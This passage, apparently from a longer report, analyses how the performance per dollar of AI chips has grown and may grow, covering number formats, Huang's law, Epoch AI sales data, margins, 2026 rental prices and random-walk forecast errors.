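|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit operations per second (trillions) | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| 8-bit operations per second (trillions) | not supported | 2,000 | not supported |
| Advertised speed | 1,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Bit-weighted speed | 16,000 | 16,000 | 32,000 |
| Bit-weighted speed per dollar | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.6 |

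The bit-weighted measure multiplies operations per second by the number of bits in each value. American export rules call it Total Processing Performance and use whichever format gives the highest result. In the example, the faster circuits double this measure, while the shorter format does not increase it.

This is strict, because a developer whose model works equally well with 8-bit numbers does get twice as many calculations from the second chip, and can read twice as many numbers from memory per second. But the company cannot keep halving the number of bits for long, since two more halvings would take it from four bits to one.

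Bit-weighted speed, which is operations per second multiplied by the bits in each number, is unaffected by a shorter format only if halving the bits doubles the operations per second. NVIDIA's B300 does 4,500 trillion operations per second with 8-bit numbers and 14,000 trillion with 4-bit numbers. Its bit-weighted speed is therefore 36,000 trillion at 8 bits and 56,000 trillion at 4 bits, which is 56% higher.

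The measure also does not remove the gain from matrix units. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023) reports that speed doubled every 2.3 years across 47 AI chips, and that switching from ordinary 32-bit arithmetic to matrix units with 16-bit numbers brought a further speedup of about ten times. Rahman's *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years* (2024) gives the same rate, expressed as 36% a year, for 16-bit arithmetic, and also treats matrix units as an additional gain.

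Del Sozzo and colleagues object to separating ordinary cores from matrix units, because a chip has limited space for both. They combined the two and found that 16-bit speed grew by 62% a year. They estimate that speed per dollar grew by 41% a year, compared with Epoch's 30%. Their approach better describes what buyers got for their money, but Epoch's is safer for forecasting because the first switch to matrix units will not happen again.

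The 41% includes nearly all of that switch. Chips before 2016 had no 16-bit hardware, so the researchers entered their 32-bit speed instead. Spread over 18 years, a tenfold gain comes to

ln 10 / 18 = 0.128 a year

Subtracting the jump from the full trend of 0.342 a year leaves 0.214, or growth of 24% a year and a doubling time of 3.2 years. Even this may be too high, because a regression can give a jump near the middle of a series up to one and a half times the weight it would have if spread evenly over the period. With the full one and a half times weight, growth without the jump would be 16% a year. Coyle and Hampton's slower rate for graphics processors after 2015, about 21% a year at 32 bits, lies between the two estimates. Matrix units and shorter formats thus arrived as the older sources of growth were weakening.

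Designers also made room for matrix units by giving less space to other functions. In 2025 AMD's fastest datacenter chip was 63 times as fast as NVIDIA's at 64-bit arithmetic, which scientists need more than AI developers do. Ordinary 32-bit speed rose only from 67 trillion operations per second on NVIDIA's H200 to 80 trillion on the later Blackwell Ultra, according to Epoch AI. NVIDIA can keep shifting space to matrix units only until the other functions have little left.

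### Huang's law

"Huang's law", named after NVIDIA's chief executive Jensen Huang, is the claim that graphics processors improve much faster than Moore's law would suggest. It has no fixed definition. In 2022 Epoch AI used what it took to be Huang's original wording, a 25-fold improvement every five years. That is a doubling every 1.1 years, far faster than anything in Epoch's data.

In 2024 NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, presented a thousandfold gain in chip performance over eight years. NVIDIA's P100 of 2016 did 19 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, and its B200 of 2024 did 20,000 trillion on 4-bit numbers. That is growth of 138% a year, or a doubling every 0.8 years, but part of it comes from using less precise numbers.

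The second figure also assumes sparsity, a feature that lets a chip skip half of the multiplications in models where at least two of every four consecutive values are zero. The rough breakdown of the gain below uses Epoch's 2023 estimate for the contribution of matrix units (a factor of ten, half of which comes from the shorter format).

| Source of the gain | Factor |
|---|---|
| 4-bit instead of 16-bit numbers | 4 |
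| Skipping zeros | 2 |
| Two pieces of silicon instead of one | 2 |
| Matrix units | about 5 |
| Everything else | about 13 |

A 13-fold gain in eight years is 38% a year, or a doubling every 2.2 years. None of these figures is adjusted for price. Del Sozzo and colleagues call Huang's figure inflated because it mixes number formats and uses only five chips or chip generations. They consider it especially misleading for forecasting, since formats cannot keep getting shorter. Their own highest estimate, for 16-bit speed with sparsity, is 73% a year.

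### The chips that companies bought from 2023 to 2025

In 2026 Epoch AI estimated what buyers actually got for their money. It used quarterly sales of 24 AI chips and calculated

performance per dollar = total bit-weighted speed sold / total spending

for each quarter from 2023 to 2025. A popular chip therefore counts for more than a rare one. After adjustment for inflation, performance per dollar grew by 49% a year, with a 90% interval of 36% to 66%, and doubled every 1.7 years. Without the adjustment it grew by 45%, close to the 41% that Del Sozzo and colleagues found over a much longer period.

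Performance per dollar rose by about 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers switched to NVIDIA's Blackwell generation, the GB200 and GB300. The table shows chips sold in the last quarter of 2025, with performance per dollar relative to an H100 at its 2025 price.

| Chip | Performance per dollar | Spending (billions of dollars) |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA H100 and H200 | 1.00 | 0.6 |
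| NVIDIA GB200 | 1.76 | 15.5 |
| NVIDIA GB300 | 2.33 | 32.0 |
| Amazon Trainium2 | 4.38 | 1.3 |
| Google TPU v6e | 5.88 | 1.6 |
| Others | 2.42 | 9.0 |

These twelve quarters cover little more than one change of chip generation. Successive quarters consist mostly of the same chips, so they are not independent observations, and the published interval probably understates the uncertainty. The yearly doubling after mid-2024 is a poor guide to future growth because it measures how quickly buyers moved to a better chip, and once nearly all of them have moved, further growth depends on the next generation.

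The mix of chips also affected the early, flat period. NVIDIA designed the H20 mainly for export to China under American restrictions, and it offered only about a third as much performance per dollar as the H100. Its sales began in 2024 and lowered the average. Excluding it from Epoch's data roughly doubles the growth rate between the first quarter of 2023 and the second quarter of 2024, to about 12% a year.

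The extra credit for 4-bit arithmetic raises the later figures. Epoch's roughly 200-fold gain in speed from the P100 to the GB300 matches only the GB300's 4-bit rating. If the GB300 has the same ratio of 4-bit to 8-bit speed as the B300, its performance per dollar at 8 bits is about 1.5, lower than the GB200's. For buyers who cannot use 4-bit numbers, average growth between the first and last quarters would then be 30% a year instead of 40%. (The fitted trend of 49% is higher than 40% because it uses every quarter.)

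Epoch used estimated sale prices for NVIDIA's chips. Google and Amazon design chips mainly for their own datacenters, so Epoch priced those at what the companies pay their manufacturing partners. This overstates the performance per dollar an outside buyer would get from the TPU and Trainium, but it did not inflate the growth rate. The NVIDIA chips that Epoch lists separately improved by 46% a year between the first and last quarters, compared with 40% for all chips.

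### Manufacturing cost and margins

A chip's price depends on its manufacturing cost and on the seller's gross margin, the share of the price left after that cost:

price = manufacturing cost / (1 − margin)

Epoch AI's *NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half* puts the chip's margin at about 80%, which implies a price of around $32,000. Memory costs $2,900, and packaging, which connects the memory to the logic, costs $1,100. The logic silicon, which does the calculations, accounts for less than 15% of the production cost, so cheaper logic would reduce that cost only slightly, although denser logic still makes the chip faster.

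These figures are uncertain because companies do not publish most of them. Epoch AI assumed, for example, that between 40% and 70% of the logic pieces work. NVIDIA also sells most Blackwell chips inside larger systems, probably at lower margins.

If competition cut the margin on a B200 from 80% to 50%, its price would drop from $32,000 to $12,800. Performance per dollar would rise 2.5-fold, equal to 2.3 years of progress at Epoch's rate of 49% a year. Like any gain from a change in margins, this would be a one-time gain.

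Part of Blackwell's advantage may have come from a lower margin. The research firm SemiAnalysis put the margin on the H100 above 85%, so the chip sold for at least 6.7 times what it cost to make. For the B200, the ratio is about five. If both estimates are right, the lower margin alone raised the B200's performance per dollar by a third. But the estimates come from different analysts, so the difference could also reflect their methods.

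Margins also explain much of the gap in performance per dollar between NVIDIA's and Google's chips. Assuming the B200's margin of 80%, a GB200 priced at manufacturing cost would score about 8.8 on Epoch's scale, well above the 5.9 of Google's TPU v6e. Google's price includes its manufacturing partner's margin, so the two figures are not fully comparable, but they are not evidence that Google's chip is cheaper to make relative to its speed.

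### Prices and rents in 2026

Rents rose first. Tunguz reported in spring 2026 that the hourly rent for a B200, on an index from the trading platform Ornn, had risen from $2.31 in early March to $4.95 six weeks later. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* described surge pricing in the rental market. *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (정, 2026) reported that the B200 cost $6.75 an hour on Ornn's platform by early September. The hourly rent for the four-year-old H100 had risen 22% in a month, to $3.28, because companies that could not get newer chips rented old ones.

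The performance per dollar of renting a B200 fell by almost two thirds between March and September, a loss equal to 2.7 years of progress at Epoch's rate. Most of the benefit of newer chips also went to owners rather than renters. The B200 has about 2.5 times the bit-weighted speed of the H100 but cost 2.1 times as much to rent, so it was only about 20% better value. Buyers of the GB200, which uses the same generation of chip, got 76% more performance per dollar in late 2025.

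The size of the increase in rents depends on the measure. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reported a rate of $2.74 from an index of actual deals in mid-October and a median advertised rate of $3.53. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (2026) found that the median advertised rent for the newest group of chips rose from $2.12 in October 2024 to $5.45 in November 2026, while the median for the oldest group fell from $1.77 to $1.06. The models on offer changed over that time, so part of the rise may come from more expensive chips joining the newest group.

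The market seems to have expected the shortage to ease. TMTPost's *11月英伟达B200现货租赁价格较半年前上涨28%* cites Silicon Data figures showing that spot rents for the B200 rose by 28% between May and November, while prices for 24-month contracts rose by only 14%. At the end of November, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* reported a sudden excess of supply. Rents had started to fall by then, though they were still above their May level.

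Purchase prices moved less. Fortune's *Nvidia customers notified about AI-related price hikes above 15%* (2026), a Bloomberg story, reports that the prices of many servers with NVIDIA chips will rise by over 15% from early 2027 because of memory costs. A 15% increase cancels about four months of progress at Epoch's rate. If prices then stay at the new level, the growth rate does not change.

Memory prices could keep rising. Hart (2026), in *HBM4 Prices Set to Double for AI Chip Makers by 2027*, cites a Korean report that contract prices for the newest memory will rise by 121% in 2027, from about $600 to $1,300 for a 36-gigabyte stack. For a chip with the B200's costs, this would add about $3,500. The chip's price would rise by 11% if NVIDIA passed on only the extra cost, or by 55% if it kept its margin at 80%. The reported increase for servers is much closer to 11%, so NVIDIA is probably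 accepting a lower percentage margin. Its company-wide gross margin was still 75% in August.

Memory's share of the cost of AI chips was already growing before these increases. Epoch AI estimates that it rose from 52% of component spending in early 2024 to 63% in late 2025. Memory was also the slowest-improving part of the chip, with memory per dollar growing by only about 10% a year over the long run. If faster chips continue to need more memory, performance per dollar will grow more slowly even after the shortage ends, unless memory starts to get cheaper much faster.

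## Tests of past forecasts, and what they imply for AI hardware

Forecasters who extended a past growth rate of price-performance by ten years could be wrong by a factor of 20, depending on which years they measured. For AI chips, the growth rates researchers have measured imply 8 to 59 times as much performance per dollar in ten years. AI progress depends more on spending than on cheaper hardware, which accounts for only about a quarter of the growth in the computing power used to train leading models.

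### One question, two windows

In March 2015, AI Impacts reported that performance per dollar had grown tenfold about every four years over the previous quarter-century. In late 2017, its *Recent trend in the cost of computing* found that performance per dollar for the cheapest hardware was growing tenfold only every 10 to 16 years. The table extends both rates by ten years and compares them with the rates that Del Sozzo and colleagues measured for NVIDIA's datacenter chips.

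| Rate | Calculation | Gain in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Tenfold every 4 years | 10^(10/4) | 316 times |
| Tenfold every 10 years | 10^(10/10) | 10 times |
| Tenfold every 16 years | 10^(10/16) | 4 times |
| AI chips, 32-bit (31.3% a year) | 1.313^10 | 15 times |
| AI chips, 16-bit (40.8% a year) | 1.408^10 | 31 times |

The forecast from the long window was 10 to 21 times too high, while the one from the short window was too low by a factor of 1.5 to 7.

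This comparison is rough because the AI chip rates are averages for 2007–2025 and use launch prices that are not adjusted for inflation. Adjusting for inflation of 3% a year would raise the gains to about 20 and 41 times. Comparing two actual chips gives a similar result. Epoch AI calculates that, after inflation, NVIDIA's 2025 GB300 is about 37 times as cost-effective as the P100 was at its 2016 launch price. That figure uses the GB300's 4-bit rating, and it would be about 24 for a buyer who needs 8-bit numbers.

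The long window failed because it included the 1990s, when ordinary processors improved faster than ever before. That growth had slowed by 2015, but the 25-year average barely reflected the slowdown.

The forecast from the short window failed for a different reason. It missed the arrival of matrix units, which even the 32-bit figure for AI chips includes from 2020. AI Impacts measured ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, mostly on gaming cards, and its forecast held up well on that measure. Coyle and Hampton's doubling time of 3.7 years for graphics processors after 2015 gives a gain of 6.5 times in ten years, inside the predicted range. AI Impacts had looked at Google's TPU, a chip built around a matrix unit, but set it aside because graphics processors seemed cheaper.

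AI Impacts acknowledged problems with its data. Twice, the same benchmark gave substantially different results at different times. Its researchers often got an unbelievable answer and searched until they found the error, and they warned that any remaining errors would probably make the results look believable. *Price performance Moore's Law seems slow* adds that hardware was often much cheaper than past trends would have predicted, even though the recent trend was slower. AI Impacts suspected that this discrepancy came from bad conversions between measures or an unrecorded period of fast growth.

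One useful check came from PassMark, a company that publishes benchmark results and lists the graphics processors that offer the best value. Archived copies of the list showed performance per dollar doubling every 3.7 years, or growing tenfold every 12 years.

### Flamm's and Cotra's expectations

In 2020, Flamm predicted that computing costs, including energy use per computation, would fall much more slowly than in the past. He thought software might replace hardware as the main focus of innovation for the next 50 years. He went further in his conclusion, writing that the cost and energy use of a computation were unlikely to fall as computing capacity grew unless software kept improving significantly.

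For AI chips, whether the milder prediction was right depends on the baseline. Their performance per dollar on 16-bit numbers has grown at a natural logarithmic rate of 34% a year, which is less than half the 74% that Nordhaus found for 1985–1995 but not far below his average of about 43% since 1940. For ordinary processors, the prediction was right against either baseline.

The stronger prediction was wrong for AI chips. A study that Flamm himself co-wrote with Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the chips' performance per dollar was rising. It also found that the 16-bit performance per watt of each year's fastest NVIDIA chip grew by 55% a year, doubling every 1.57 years. Koomey and colleagues had found the same doubling time for computers from 1946 to 2009. Much of the recent growth came from matrix units and 16-bit hardware, so it does not show that Dennard scaling has returned.

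Also in 2020, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, published a draft report on when AI might transform the economy. It estimated how much computation such an AI would need and when somebody could afford it, which required a forecast of hardware prices. As Epoch AI quotes the report, Cotra assumed that performance per dollar would double about every 2.5 years around 2025. This was slower than Moore's law but faster than the doubling every three to four years that she estimated for 2008–2018.

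Cotra's doubling time of 2.5 years means a fourfold gain in five years. In Epoch's sales data, the GB300 (2025) gives 3.7 times as much performance per dollar at 4 bits as the A100 (2020) gave at its early-2023 price. At 8 bits the gain is about 2.4 times. Cotra's growth rate was close for buyers who can use 4-bit numbers and somewhat too high for others.

Her starting level was too low. The model assumed that a dollar would buy 4 × 10¹⁷ operations in 2025. Epoch's average for chips sold at the end of that year, converted to 16-bit operations, is about 9 × 10¹⁰ per second for each dollar. A chip that runs for three years at a third of its peak speed then performs

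9 × 10¹⁰ × 9.5 × 10⁷ seconds / 3 ≈ 3 × 10¹⁸ operations per dollar

or about seven times as many as Cotra assumed. If the chip accounts for only half the cost of a complete system, the ratio is still three or four.

Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* says the Bio Anchors report anticipated the AI boom, but that its central date for human-level AI, in the 2050s, is no longer plausible. The hardware growth rate can explain little of that miss. If performance per dollar had doubled every two years instead of every 2.5, it would have been only 1.4 times higher after five years than at the slower rate.

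### Epoch AI's projected limits

Cotra also assumed that performance per dollar could rise to at most about a million times its 2020 level. In 2022, Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance* tried to calculate a limit for graphics processors from their physical features. The researchers found that transistor size and the number of cores explained almost all the growth in speed across 1,948 models released between 2006 and 2021. They then projected each variable forward until it reached a limit.

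They assumed that transistors would stop shrinking at a size between 0.7 and 3 nanometres. By their account, 0.7 nanometres is roughly the size of a single silicon atom. After that, designers could still add cores by building each one from fewer transistors. The fewest transistors per core in the data was 600,000, or about 2.4 million among chips used in machine learning. In the median projection, transistors stop shrinking in 2030 and core counts stop growing in 2033. Speed levels off between 2027 and 2035 at 100 to 1,000 trillion operations per second.

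NVIDIA's Blackwell Ultra, at 80 trillion, is already close to the bottom of that range, but the projection covers only ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, not matrix units. Growth in ordinary 32-bit speed has slowed largely because NVIDIA devotes chip space to matrix units instead, so the slowdown is weak evidence that transistors have reached a physical limit. The projected ceiling has mattered little for AI so far.

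A bigger problem is that the model measures transistor size by the names of technology nodes, which no longer correspond to a feature size. Shrinking real features from 3 to 2 nanometres would raise density by a factor of (3/2)² = 2.25, but TSMC's move from its 3 nm to its 2 nm node reportedly raised it by 15%. Node names can therefore reach the assumed limit long before transistors do. On the other hand, the model assumes that transistors keep shrinking at the old pace until they stop, and that pace has already slowed.

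The researchers list other omissions, including chips that stack circuits in three dimensions and entirely different kinds of computer. They also appear to have made a mistake in converting the limit to price-performance. They give it as 10²² to 10²³ operations per dollar, but this is the number of operations one chip would perform in three years, before dividing by its price. For a $10,000 chip, the limit would be 10¹⁸ to 10¹⁹ operations per dollar.

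Estimates based on energy leave more room for improvement. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* cites an Epoch estimate that conventional chips could still become about 200 times as energy-efficient. That would take 12 years at 55% a year, or 20 years at Koomey's slower rate since 2000, a doubling every 2.6 years.

### A random walk with drift

None of these forecasts came with a tested estimate of its error. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how large such errors usually are. They collected cost data for 66 technologies, from transistors and solar panels to beer, and kept the 53 whose costs had fallen significantly. They then chose a past date, forecast later costs using only data from the few years before it, and compared the forecast with the actual costs.

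They treated the logarithm of cost, y, as a random walk with drift:

yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + μ + nₜ

Each year, y changes by an average amount μ, the drift, plus a random shock n with standard deviation K. The random walk forecast starts from the latest observed cost and extends the average yearly change. A line fitted to the whole series instead assumes that cost will return to the trend. If a new chip is twice as good as the trend, the fitted line predicts that its advantage will disappear, while the random walk predicts that it will last. The random walk therefore handles a level jump better, although a jump in the period used to estimate the drift also inflates that estimate.

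If an analyst estimates the drift from m yearly changes and forecasts τ years ahead, the variance of the error is

K² × (τ + τ²/m)

The term τ comes from random shocks, which accumulate over time, and τ²/m comes from misjudging the drift, an error that repeats every year. For a ten-year forecast from five years of data, the terms are 10 and 20, so most of the variance comes from misjudging the drift. With 20 years of data, the second term falls to 5.

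Farmer and Lafond made 6,391 forecasts of up to 20 years, each from only five yearly changes. Errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. The researchers attributed this to correlation between shocks, meaning that a good year tends to follow a good year. The formula fitted well once they corrected for this.

Nobody has published a value of K for AI chips, but one can be estimated from the 53 technologies. Those that improved faster were also more erratic, and K was on average 0.02 plus 0.76 times the yearly rate of improvement. For 16-bit performance per dollar, which has a yearly rate of 0.342, this gives K = 0.28. The table applies the method to a drift estimated from 18 years of data. The error columns show one standard deviation as a factor. About two thirds of outcomes should lie between the central forecast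 divided by this factor and the forecast multiplied by it.

| Years ahead | Central forecast | Error factor, independent shocks | Error factor, correlated shocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 times | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 5 | 5.5 times | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 31 times | 3.0 | 4.4 |
| 20 | 940 times | 6.2 | 12 |

If shocks are correlated, the likely gain over ten years is 7 to 135 times. This range may be too wide, because transistor costs were steadier than the general relationship implies. If AI chips resemble transistors in this respect, the ten-year error factor is 2.4 and the range is 13 to 73 times.

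A weakness of the tests is that Farmer and Lafond included only technologies whose costs had fallen over the whole record, which a forecaster at the time could not have known. This excluded nuclear power, whose costs had risen by 13% a year. Only four of the 53 technologies are computer or electronic hardware. Longer-range forecasts also tended to be slightly too optimistic.

Forecasting costs from cumulative production instead of dates does not improve accuracy much. Under Wright's law, costs fall by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compared forecasts from this rule with forecasts from a time trend and found that their errors were mostly in the same direction and of similar size.

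### When the drift itself changes

The random walk model assumes that the drift stays the same. Farmer and Lafond knew that trends sometimes break, and their measured errors include the effects of past breaks. They concluded that breaks were not large or common enough to make forecasting useless. However, they did not model breaks, and they noted that errors can grow faster than their formula predicts if the drift changes.

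If the growth rate of AI chips falls from 0.34 to 0.17 just after a forecast, the forecast will be too high by a factor of 1.2 after one year, 2.3 after five and 5.5 after ten. More data from before the change would not reduce these errors. *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future* (2010) argues more generally that any mathematical description of a technology's cost is likely to fail when the technology changes substantially.

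One way to allow for this is to use past rate changes as a guide to future ones. The table takes the changes from Nordhaus's series and from Coyle and Hampton's average for ordinary processors, and adds each to the current 16-bit rate for AI chips. If the current rate did not change, the ten-year gain would be 31-fold.

| Past change | Change in yearly rate (natural log) | Ten-year gain if it happened again |
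|---|---|---|
| 1955 | −2.6 points | 24 times |
| 1965 | −6.2 points | 16 times |
| 1975 | −14.7 points | 7 times |
| 1985 | +52.7 points | 5,900 times |
| 1995 | −13.5 points | 8 times |
| 2005 | −24.2 points | 3 times |
| 2015 | −17.5 points | 5 times |

Six of the seven changes were slowdowns, and the median outcome is an eightfold gain. The single acceleration was larger than any two slowdowns combined. A forecast based on this history would therefore put the most likely outcome below the current trend and assign a small probability to one far above it. An analyst could produce a full distribution by repeatedly drawing one of these changes at random, adding it to the current rate, and then adding the random walk's yearly shocks.

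Seven changes are far too few to give exact probabilities. The 1955 slowdown could be an artifact of the jump in the 1940s, and the 2005 slowdown may have come later. Accelerations may also be more likely after a slow period, as in the 1980s. If so, the table understates the chance of a recovery after a future slowdown.

### Ten years ahead

Three of the doubling times in earlier studies cover most of the plausible range.

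| Doubling time | Evidence | Calculation | Gain in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 years | AI chips sold in 2023–2025 | 2^(10/1.7) | 59 times |
| 2.1 years | Graphics processors that AI researchers used, up to 2021 | 2^(10/2.1) | 27 times |
| 3.4 years | Ordinary processors, 2005–2015 | 2^(10/3.4) | 8 times |

The fastest rate deserves the least weight, because it covers only one major change of chip generation and includes the gain from 4-bit arithmetic.

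The middle rate is based on much more data and is close to the two-year doubling time that Del Sozzo and colleagues found for 2007–2025. But without the one-time switch to matrix units, their estimate would be about 3.2 years, close to the slowest rate in the table. A forecaster who expects no further gains of this kind should use about 3.4 years, even though that figure comes from ordinary processors.

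But designers have found new one-time gains before, including extra cores and shorter number formats, and it would be odd to assume they will never find another. A forecaster might give the three rates, from fastest to slowest, weights of 20%, 40% and 40%, for an average of 4.3 doublings, or a gain of about 19 times. Raising the middle rate's weight to 60% and lowering the slowest rate's to 20% would increase the gain to 24 times.

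Profit margins add uncertainty in both directions. A fall in NVIDIA's margin from 80% to 50%, for example, would raise the slowest projection from 8-fold to 19-fold growth. Expensive memory could slow growth.

The view that price-performance will grow much faster than a doubling every two to three years deserves little weight. *Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance* argues that such doubling times are poor predictors because Kurzweil's long-run trend continued until 2023, but the hardware records reviewed earlier put price-performance in that year at least 20 times below his curve.

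### How much cheaper hardware contributes to AI progress

According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, the computation used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Developers achieved this by using more chips, training for longer and buying better chips. Performance per dollar has grown by a factor of about 1.5 a year, so its share of the growth, measured in logarithms, is

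ln 1.5 / ln 5 = 0.405 / 1.609 = 25%

Increased spending accounts for most of the rest of the growth. Epoch estimates that training costs grow 3.5 times a year, and multiplying this by the hardware factor of 1.49 gives 5.2, close to the growth in computation. The spending figure already includes most of the effect of longer training runs, because they use the same chips for more hours. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) had earlier estimated that the cost of the largest training runs had grown only 2.4 times a year since 2016. With that figure, hardware's share would be about 31%.

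Cheaper hardware matters more for the total amount of AI computing, which also includes running models for users. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of 2.5 a year since 2024, and better performance per dollar accounts for about 44% of that growth.

Spending on training cannot keep growing 3.5-fold a year for long, because a run that cost $1 billion would cost $525 billion after five years. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year between the decision to build and the finished system. On current trends, a company would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but longer lead times would delay it to around 2035. For a while, a company could still expand its largest training runs faster than its total computing capacity by giving them a larger share of its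 chips.

The next table shows what happens if spending growth slows to 20% a year, if performance per dollar doubles only every 3.4 years, or both.

| Yearly growth in spending | Yearly growth in performance per dollar | Training computation after five years |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 times | 1.49 times | 3,900 times |
| 3.5 times | 1.23 times | 1,500 times |
| 1.2 times | 1.49 times | 18 times |
| 1.2 times | 1.23 times | 7 times |

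While spending grows rapidly, slower hardware progress delays developers only modestly. They would have 1,500 times as much computation instead of 3,900 times, and would reach that lower level about seven months later than they otherwise would. If spending growth slows to 20%, hardware's share of the remaining growth in computation rises from a quarter to more than two thirds, and a hardware slowdown would delay the same milestones by years.

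Even the worst case in the table would not stop AI progress. Developers would keep the chips they already have, and training computation would still grow by almost 50% a year. They could also find methods that need less computation for the same result, as Flamm expected of software generally, although testing those methods also takes computation. The cost of using AI would fall more slowly, which would matter most for products that keep many agents running for hours.

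### Another break like the 1940s

The cost of a calculation fell by a factor of about 110 between 1940 and 1950, and performance per dollar kept growing rapidly afterward. To repeat that jump, a new technology would have to beat the conventional chips on sale at its launch by the same factor. If it took ten years to reach the market and conventional chips became 27 times better in the meantime, it would need to offer 3,000 times as much performance per dollar as today's chips. To match the change in growth rate as well, its performance per dollar would then have to double about every 11 months.

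Physical limits allow a gain of that size. According to Forethought, chips could become about a million times as energy-efficient if they approached Landauer's limit, the minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information. That is 5,000 times the improvement left in conventional chips. Reversible computers, which avoid erasing information, could in principle be even more efficient.

However, lower energy use alone would not make computing much cheaper. At the chip and electricity prices used earlier, eliminating an AI chip's electricity use over four years would save only about 9% of the combined cost of the chip and electricity, plus some spending on cooling and power equipment. Most of the benefit would have to come from fitting more computation into each chip, which heat now prevents.

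A better switch would also solve a smaller part of the problem than the vacuum tube did in the 1940s. Logic silicon is now a small part of an AI chip's production cost, and many programs already wait for data from memory, so a new kind of logic would produce a hundredfold gain only if memory improved equally.

AI training does not yet urgently need a new kind of hardware. In *Limits to the energy efficiency of CMOS microprocessors*, Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu conclude that training runs would probably need radically different hardware only beyond 10³⁵ operations. One of their examples is adiabatic computing, which recovers some of the energy that ordinary circuits lose as heat.

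The best argument for a break is that fast-growing rewards give companies far more reason to look for alternatives. According to Epoch AI, buyers spent about $60 billion on AI chips in the last quarter of 2025, 16 times as much as in the first quarter of 2023. Growth can also speed up sharply without a new kind of switch, as it did in 1985 through better designs and a mass market. But AI chips already have a huge market and highly specialised designs, so it is less clear where a similar gain would come from.

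Price-performance has accelerated by more than 40 percentage points twice since 1850, or about once every nine decades, which suggests a roughly 11% chance of another such acceleration in the next ten years. This estimate is very rough because it rests on only two events, and products now on sale suggest a lower one. In 1946, ENIAC gave 25 times as many calculations per dollar as the best relay machine of the previous year. No chip in Epoch's sales data has a comparable lead. The one with the most performance per dollar, Google's TPU v6e, gives 2.5 times as much as NVIDIA's GB300, and much of that difference reflects NVIDIA's profit margin.
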